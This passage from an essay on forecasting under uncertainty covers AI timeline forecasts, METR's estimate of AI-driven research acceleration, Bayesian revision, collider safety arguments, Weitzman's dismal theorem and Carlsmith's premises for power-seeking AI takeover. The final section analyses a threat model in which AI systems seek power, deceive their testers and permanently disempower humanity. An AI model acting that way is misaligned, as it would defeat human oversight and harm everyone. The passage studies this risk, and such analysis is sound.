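The forecast still relied on faster-than-exponential growth. METR's 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours that April, so reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take 10.4 doublings. At four months each, those doublings would take until autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would end in mid-2028. Feedback from automated research could also shorten the wait, so Kokotajlo's date does not depend on that exact curve. But titotal's objection still applied to any forecast that got its acceleration from the curve alone.

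By August the authors agreed that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon an automated coder needs, and different views about how far the trend would accelerate led to vastly different dates. They added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One extrapolates AI company revenue. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

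A simplified version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds only three and a half months, but lowering the present uplift to 1.2 adds almost a year, so the forecast's main weakness is the measurement of present uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, figures METR considered too low.

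Each author weighted the three methods and combined them in a mixture. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* charts the resulting all-things-considered forecasts for the automated coder, which assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
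| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early percentiles are within five months of each other, while the late ones are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo was more confident partly because all three methods had produced nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the parameters for every method himself, and the authors acknowledge they may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

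### METR's estimate of faster progress

The surprise came less than three months later from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

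According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

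Outsiders can't fully check either conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She now works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Effective compute grows through both more computation and better software. If AI speeds up only the software, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computation for experiments. In a simple model where labor and computation matter equally, speeding up software research by a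 factor of 3 through labor alone takes 9 (3²) times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimates, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. She raises it to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that researchers have become so much faster. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause, but not faster growth in experimental computation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation for experiments. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental computation would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

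Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median respondent would give up only 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The comparison leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total speed-up at OpenAI is probably larger, but that help can't easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

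Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a reason to doubt that the speed-up METR found on well-specified tasks applies to everything researchers do, though it doesn't contradict METR's finding.

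### Keeping the simulated histories that match

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

The authors kept the parameter distributions but discarded every simulation run that did not match the new estimate. The remaining runs, each representing one possible history, form a new distribution conditioned on that estimate. They focused on the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In the matching runs, the median date for this milestone was February 2027.

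They then added a second data point, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecast became slower. Most of the runs that matched the November value alone had risen faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in those six months. For example, one run might rise from 1.1 in May to 1.7 in November, and another from 1.2 to 1.7. Both match the November value, but adding the May estimate removes the first. The amount above 1 grows sevenfold in the first run and three-and-a-half-fold in the second. If those rates continue for another six months, the speed-up in May 2027 is 5.9 in the first run and 3.5 in the second.

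Lifland and colleagues also made simpler extrapolations that did not use the full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Software research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

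After considering all these results, every author thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and the others had expected it later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The authors' 35–65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028 depends on the further assumption that AI able to take over AI research would soon master other work. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence does not address that assumption, because progress elsewhere might depend on data that is slow to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He moved strongly toward expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately toward expecting progress to keep accelerating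 afterward without more computation. A shortage of computation for experiments could still become a problem later.

Filtering can change the weight of each simulated history, but it can't add a history that the model is unable to produce. If the model gave 1.7 a low probability because its equations were wrong, the runs that survive filtering use the same wrong equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the forecast error and reached no strong conclusion. Filtering on 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3.

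### How far a surprise should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the hypothesis that AI research is accelerating fast. If the hypothesis is true, a report like METR's has a 30% chance of appearing. If it is false, the chance is 1%. The report can appear in two ways:

- The fast hypothesis is true and the report appears: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%.
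- The fast hypothesis is false and the report appears: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%.

The report therefore had a 3.9% chance of appearing. Its appearance raises the probability of the fast hypothesis from 10% to 3 ÷ 3.9, or about 77%.

The change is so large because the report was 30 times as likely under the fast hypothesis as under the other, not simply because the report was improbable. If both hypotheses had given it a 3.9% chance, the forecaster would have been just as surprised but should still give the fast hypothesis 10%. Tadepalli's objections reduce that ratio. If extra experimental computation or a flattering benchmark could produce the same report 10% of the time without fast AI-driven acceleration, the probability of the fast hypothesis rises only to 25% (3 ÷ 12).

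The same numbers illustrate the rule that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Beforehand, the forecaster sees a 3.9% chance of moving to 77%, if the report appears, and a 96.1% chance of moving to 7.3%, if it doesn't, because the absence of such a report is slight evidence against the fast hypothesis. The weighted average of the two is 10%, the forecaster's current probability. Forecasters who expect their probability to be higher next month, on average, should raise it now.

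Revisions can follow this rule without alternating between up and down. A long series of small steps in one direction is normal when the alternative at each step is a rare, large jump in the other. Suppose the forecaster checks for independent reports of this kind in each of five months. The chance of finding none, and so of lowering the probability five times in a row, is 87%.

### The authors' medians since 2018

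The AI Futures Project has published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI. The table extends that history with the April 2026 shift from Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
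| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The consistency rule applies to probabilities, not medians, and a median tends to drift later because AGI has not yet arrived. A small change in probability can also move the median by many years. The fall in Kokotajlo's median from 2070 to 2050 was reconstructed later from two forecasts on Metaculus, where he raised the chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40%, so a change of ten percentage points appears as a change of twenty years. The entry for November 2020 refers to a different event, a "point of no return", so part of the next fall may come from the change of question.

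Lifland's record between 2021 and April 2025 looks more like slow learning. His median moved earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in total, while the absence of AGI should have pushed it later. These moves were too large to be the small steps that a forecaster can expect between rare surprises. In 2021 he had assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased toward early dates, which may have made him discount their arguments too heavily. He attributed subsequent changes to benchmark results, GPT-4 and early versions of the timelines model, but said the move from 2038 to 2035 came partly from spending time around people with earlier forecasts. If he already knew what they believed, spending time with them gave him little new evidence.

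Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly criticizes the people who revised sharply after METR's report. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Someone who believed that figure had less reason to be surprised in November. But the AI Futures authors had last published in August, so we can't tell from their record how much they had already changed their minds by October.

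The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test for excessive revision in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure the movement of a belief by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If today's probability is p and tomorrow's is q, the consistency rule makes the average of q equal to p. It follows that

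average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q).

The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Consistent forecasters can therefore change their minds a lot, but on average they must become more certain as they do. Too much movement suggests that they overreact to news, and too little suggests that they underreact.

As a rough example, Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was at least 50% in January 2025, when his median was 2027, and about 20% in January 2026. In November 2026 each author's figure was between 35% and 65%. If his first and last figures were both 50%, the squared changes add up to 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, though he was no more certain at the end than at the start. Part of the rise may be due to a change in the question, because since August the forecasts have assumed no deliberate slowdown.

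Even without that complication, the swing would not prove that he overreacted. A consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of his possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely he is to reach each one. Starting from 50%, he therefore has at most a 62.5% chance of falling to 20%, reached if every other path leads to 100%. From 20%, he has at most a 40% chance of returning to 50%, reached if every other path leads to 0%. The whole swing can therefore have up to a 25% chance of happening.

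Augenblick and Rabin's equality holds on average, so a convincing test needs many separate questions. They applied it to large sets of forecasts from individuals, algorithms and markets. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss the same evidence with each other and revise forecasts of essentially one event, so their records are not independent tests. A forecaster can also pass this test, like a calibration test, without knowing much.

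## The Large Hadron Collider safety calculation: when the argument itself may be wrong

Halstead lowered his simulation's probability of an automated coder by 2030 because the simulation might be wrong. The same kind of doubt can raise a calculated chance of disaster from one in a billion to one in a million. Physicists faced this problem when they tried to show that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth.

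### Cosmic rays as earlier experiments

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energy. Before it started, critics worried about what the collisions might produce. A microscopic black hole might swallow the Earth. A "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the usual two kinds, might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum might expand and destroy the universe.

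The main evidence against all three came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have always hit the Earth. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that about 5 × 10^-14 cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy strike each square centimeter per second. Over the Earth's whole surface (5 × 10^18 square centimeters) and 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10^22 collisions. About 2 × 10^17 were expected in the collider's two main detectors over the whole program, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of more than 100,000 such programs on Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

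Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no danger and gave no probability. Under Laplace's rule, 100,000 safe programs imply a chance of about one in 100,000 that the next one ends in disaster. But the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, because nobody would be alive to observe a failure. The survival of distant stars is better evidence because people could observe their destruction.

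The comparison is also weak because the products of the collisions can move at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, whatever it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and may break up or leave the Earth. Two beams that meet head-on can create something slow enough to stay. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed this problem when they studied strangelets at an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). They instead considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, since some of these collisions leave slow products. Any dangerous strangelets would have collected in newly forming stars and blown them up. If the chance of making one were above 10^-19 per collision, astronomers would see at least 50% more exploding stars than they do. RHIC planned 2 × 10^10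 collisions a year for ten years, so the chance of disaster was below 2 × 10^-8.

Dar and colleagues added that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that their bound doesn't support this. At the highest rate it allows, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time is 63%. Even over ten years, the chance could be as high as 2 × 10^-8, which for six billion people means 120 expected deaths. RHIC's safety panel had at first described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the comment after Kent objected. Kent also stressed that these figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower, or zero.

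### Three layers of argument about black holes

The argument that colliders would not cause a black hole disaster changed as physics did. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek argued that colliders of the time could not make black holes, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate. Almost all physicists accepted this process, called Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it.

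Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if the theory were wrong. Their case has three layers:

- **Decay.** Basic quantum principles imply that such a black hole would vanish in about 10^-27 seconds.
- **Charge.** If it didn't vanish, it would usually have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and both are still here.
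- **Dense stars.** If it were both stable and neutral, its growth would depend on the distance at which extra dimensions of space stop strengthening gravity. Below 20 nanometers, it would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. Above about 1.5 nanometers, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, dense old stars that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so every distance is covered.

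The collider produced its first collisions in 2009 and has caused no disaster. We can't infer from that record whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion, since a safe outcome was almost certain either way. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, extended the analysis to a proposed collider with about seven times the energy and ruled out stable charged black holes there too.

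### The formula for a flawed argument

A calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens without that assumption. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with a sound argument or with a flawed one. The probability of each is the chance of that kind of argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given that kind, so

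P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is sound and disaster occurs is 0.999 × 10^-9, or about one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

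A more precise calculation would hardly help, because even if the report had found one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. The second term therefore puts a floor under small probabilities but makes little difference to large ones. If the report had calculated 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw could change the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Doubt could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher.

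### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treated the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, though they noted that physics may be more reliable than medicine.

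Ord and colleagues also divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail separately. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors include dosing errors by hospital staff, which occur about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues guessed that risk analysts make a mistake in about one simple calculation in a thousand.

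Small error rates add up over a long argument. The argument for the strangelet bound has around 30 steps. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%, far larger than the bound itself, 2 × 10^-8.

Additional independent arguments lower the total probability of disaster. If a second argument also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is still one in a thousand, the second term falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if there is even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a shared mistake that invalidates both arguments, the second term is still about one in ten million.

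The first two layers of the black hole argument may be less likely to fail together than if they were independent. A black hole would lose its charge through a process much like Hawking radiation, so if the theory of evaporation is wrong, the black hole probably stays charged and the second layer holds. But the same two physicists worked out all three layers in one paper, so the layers could share mistakes. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat such calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

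### Is disaster likely even if the argument fails?

The one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster given a flaw was only an illustration, and it is the hardest number to defend. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make anything dangerous. If somebody found an error in a proof that dropping a pencil is harmless, pencils would still be harmless. With the other numbers unchanged, the total depends almost entirely on this one:

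| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The two unknown numbers, the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is, also both depend on what counts as a flaw. If every slip counts, flaws are common, but most don't change the conclusion, so disaster given a flaw is less likely. It would be a mistake to combine the rate of ordinary errors with the chance of disaster when the argument fails completely.

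The history of collider safety offers a small test of how often a flawed safety argument hides a real danger. Physicists overlooked the speed of the particles that collisions produce, and Wilczek's reason for ruling out black holes failed. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that earlier analyses had ignored a selection effect, since observers can exist only where no such disaster has killed them. Researchers corrected each flaw and still found no danger, and Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 10^-12 a year. It is encouraging that all three flaws were harmless, but Laplace's rule would still give a one-in-five chance that a fourth would hide a disaster.

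Ord and colleagues thought the chance had to be much lower than that. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. By Laplace's rule, it would take about 665 flaws in a row without a disaster to bring the estimate that low.

Stronger support has to come from physics. Kent lists five conditions for a strangelet disaster: strange matter is stable, some of it has a negative charge, the collider can make it, it survives being slowed down, and it then grows without stopping. If the safety argument were flawed and each condition had a one-in-ten chance, given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be one in 100,000. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, that adds one in a hundred million to the total chance of disaster. The one-in-ten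 figures are guesses, as the factors in multi-step estimates of AI risk often are, but they show that one in a million may be much too high.

The objection therefore succeeds against the illustrative figure but doesn't restore the original one in a billion. Using that number requires a separate argument that disaster would be extremely unlikely even if the calculation were wrong. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and the report's one in a billion is right, the average probability of disaster is still about one in ten million.

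### Why an unknown spread thickens the tail

The formula also applies to distributions. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a value above 5 is then about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is 2.5. In that case, 5 is only two standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is 2.3%. The total chance is 0.9 × 0.0000003 + 0.1 × 0.023, or about 2 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the forecaster misjudged the spread.

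Forecasters who estimate the spread from data have to average over every value the spread might have. For a bell curve, the result is a Student t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much thicker tails. Its shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, which rises with the amount of data. If the average is known and the forecaster starts with no information about the spread, four measurements give four degrees of freedom. The table shows the chance of exceeding the average by a given number of estimated standard deviations.

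| Standard deviations above average | Spread known (normal) | 30 measurements (Student t) | 4 measurements (Student t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 50 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 86,000 | 1 in 270 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 44 billion | 1 in 3,600 |

At five standard deviations, the chance with four measurements is about 4 in 1,000, or 13,000 times the figure for a normal distribution. With 30 measurements, it is still 40 times that figure.

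### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this result to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the distant future. That unit is worth more if climate damage has made people poor. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

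Weitzman assumed that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal curve with an unknown spread, so forecasts of it follow a Student t distribution. Each unit down this scale divides consumption by 2.72. A little extra consumption is about 485 million times as valuable 20 units below average as it is 10 units below. Under a normal curve, the worse outcome is about 10^65 times less likely, so it adds almost nothing to the average value of extra consumption. Under a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, it is only about 30 times less likely. Still worse outcomes add even more, and the average is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. More data can't remove the infinity, because any finite number of measurements leaves a thick tail.

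Nobody can pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of losing civilization. If avoiding a one-in-100,000 risk is worth 1% of consumption, then by his formula, avoiding a 0.5% risk is worth 83%. If avoiding the smaller risk is worth only 0.1% of consumption, avoiding the 0.5% risk is worth 33%. The result is now finite, but it depends on the value of avoiding the smaller risk, which nobody knows well.

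For the climate itself, he used 22 studies cited in 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to estimate a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After adding gases released by thawing soils and other natural stores, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". In 2021 the IPCC judged that the warming from a doubling was very likely between 2°C and 5°C, so his 5% chance of more than 7°C now looks much too high.

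### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He expanded the argument in a draft the next year, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). One objection concerns the value placed on extreme poverty. Without the floor, Weitzman's basic assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, no matter how small the chance of a hit.

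Nordhaus also showed that a thick tail alone isn't enough to produce an infinite result. If the chance of losing all but a fraction c of consumption shrinks in proportion to c^k, the result is infinite only when risk aversion is at least k + 1. He looked at falls in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found values of k mostly between about 2 and 4. With k = 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, while Weitzman considered 2 plausible. This is good evidence about wars and depressions, but no country in the data had experienced 10°C of warming. Nordhaus also put the thick tail on consumption, while Weitzman put it on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty far more likely.

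Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed about the 22 studies for the same reason that Roodman and Cotra disagreed about biological anchors. Nordhaus treated the studies as partly independent measurements of one quantity, so combining them should narrow the range. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that most climate scientists see them as different models, which calls for a mixture. Nordhaus later used ice-core records to argue for cutting off the distribution at about 12°C per doubling, which would remove the infinity.

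Weitzman had already accepted that the infinity is easy to remove. His concern was that the answer then depends on where the economist cuts off the tail, and the gap between 33% and 83% supports him. Nordhaus's stronger point is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. A huge expected loss justifies spending only if the spending reduces it, and perhaps no policy can prevent the worst outcomes.

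The theorem matters most where experience is scarce. Astronomers have tracked enough asteroids to know the odds of a large impact fairly well, so not knowing the spread adds little to those odds. Weitzman named several other risks that might be as bad as climate change at their worst, including pandemics, strangelets and "runaway computer systems". He thought climate change was the most worrying of them, but admitted this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

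## Carlsmith's estimate of AI takeover risk: multiplying the steps

A strangelet disaster requires several conditions, so a reader can estimate its probability by multiplying the chances of the conditions on Kent's list. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, used the same method for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the route to an AI takeover into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance of takeover by 2070.

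### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They base those plans on models of the world that are fairly accurate about what gaining power over people would achieve. Power is useful for almost any objective, so Carlsmith worries that systems with the wrong objectives would try to gain and keep it.

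| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
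| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the chance that all six are true is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 5.1%. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilization, whether or not it kills everyone.

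He gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems before release, unless they deceived their testers. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A world that had suffered that much might still bring its AI systems under control.

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises.

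The estimate would rise if the early premises turned out to be true. A reader in 2026 who considers the first two practically certain and leaves the other four unchanged gets 9.9%. But the other four should probably change too, because how companies have built and tested AI agents since 2021 is evidence about whether they can control more powerful ones.

### Disagreement among the reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for comments and their own probabilities. The reviewers listed in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) include philosophers and AI safety researchers, as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI Futures Project. The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from less than 0.001% to more than 75%.

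In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put similar questions to 21 superforecasters. Multiplying their medians gives 42% for the first three premises, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and 0.5% for the last three, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that companies would build such systems and find them hard to make safe, but much less likely that the result would be a catastrophe. Their 40% for premise 6 suggests that many did not consider a permanent loss of human power to be an existential catastrophe.

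Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their median for the whole argument. The two figures differ because the median forecaster can be a different person on each premise. The same group gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, although this allows 130 more years for the catastrophe than Carlsmith's argument does.

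Carlsmith said in October 2023 that he had moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven.

### How a chain makes things look unlikely

In August 2015, Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

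One cause is treating the stages as independent. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong and a 90% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 30% chance. At the start, the chance of passing any one stage is 36%, and multiplying six of those gives 0.2%. The true chance of passing all six is 5.4% (0.1 × 0.9^6 + 0.9 × 0.3^6). After four successes, the probability that the candidate is strong has risen to 90%, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 74%. Silver knew that later probabilities should assume earlier successes. But *Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that people find it hard to change their minds as much for an imagined surprise as they would for a real one.

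People also avoid probabilities near 100%. If an event has a 50% chance and is divided into ten equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of about 93%. A forecaster who gives each step 80% because it feels safer will estimate the event's probability at about 11%.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the outcome. Trump never had to pass Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had already won enough delegates. Carlsmith acknowledged that such omissions make his own product a lower bound. Somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, or systems without all three properties might seek power. He guessed that these routes would add a percentage point or two.

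Carlsmith tried to check for these errors by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. The match is weak reassurance, because he had grown used to the six-premise version and had tried to make the two consistent.

Lifland's review raised a deeper objection to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith asked what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, but a forecaster could instead ask what must happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If safety requires five successes, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of safety is 33%. Under this framing, middling probabilities make catastrophe look likely. Neither framing is neutral, so it is worth trying both and asking why if the answers differ.

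### How vague steps raise the result

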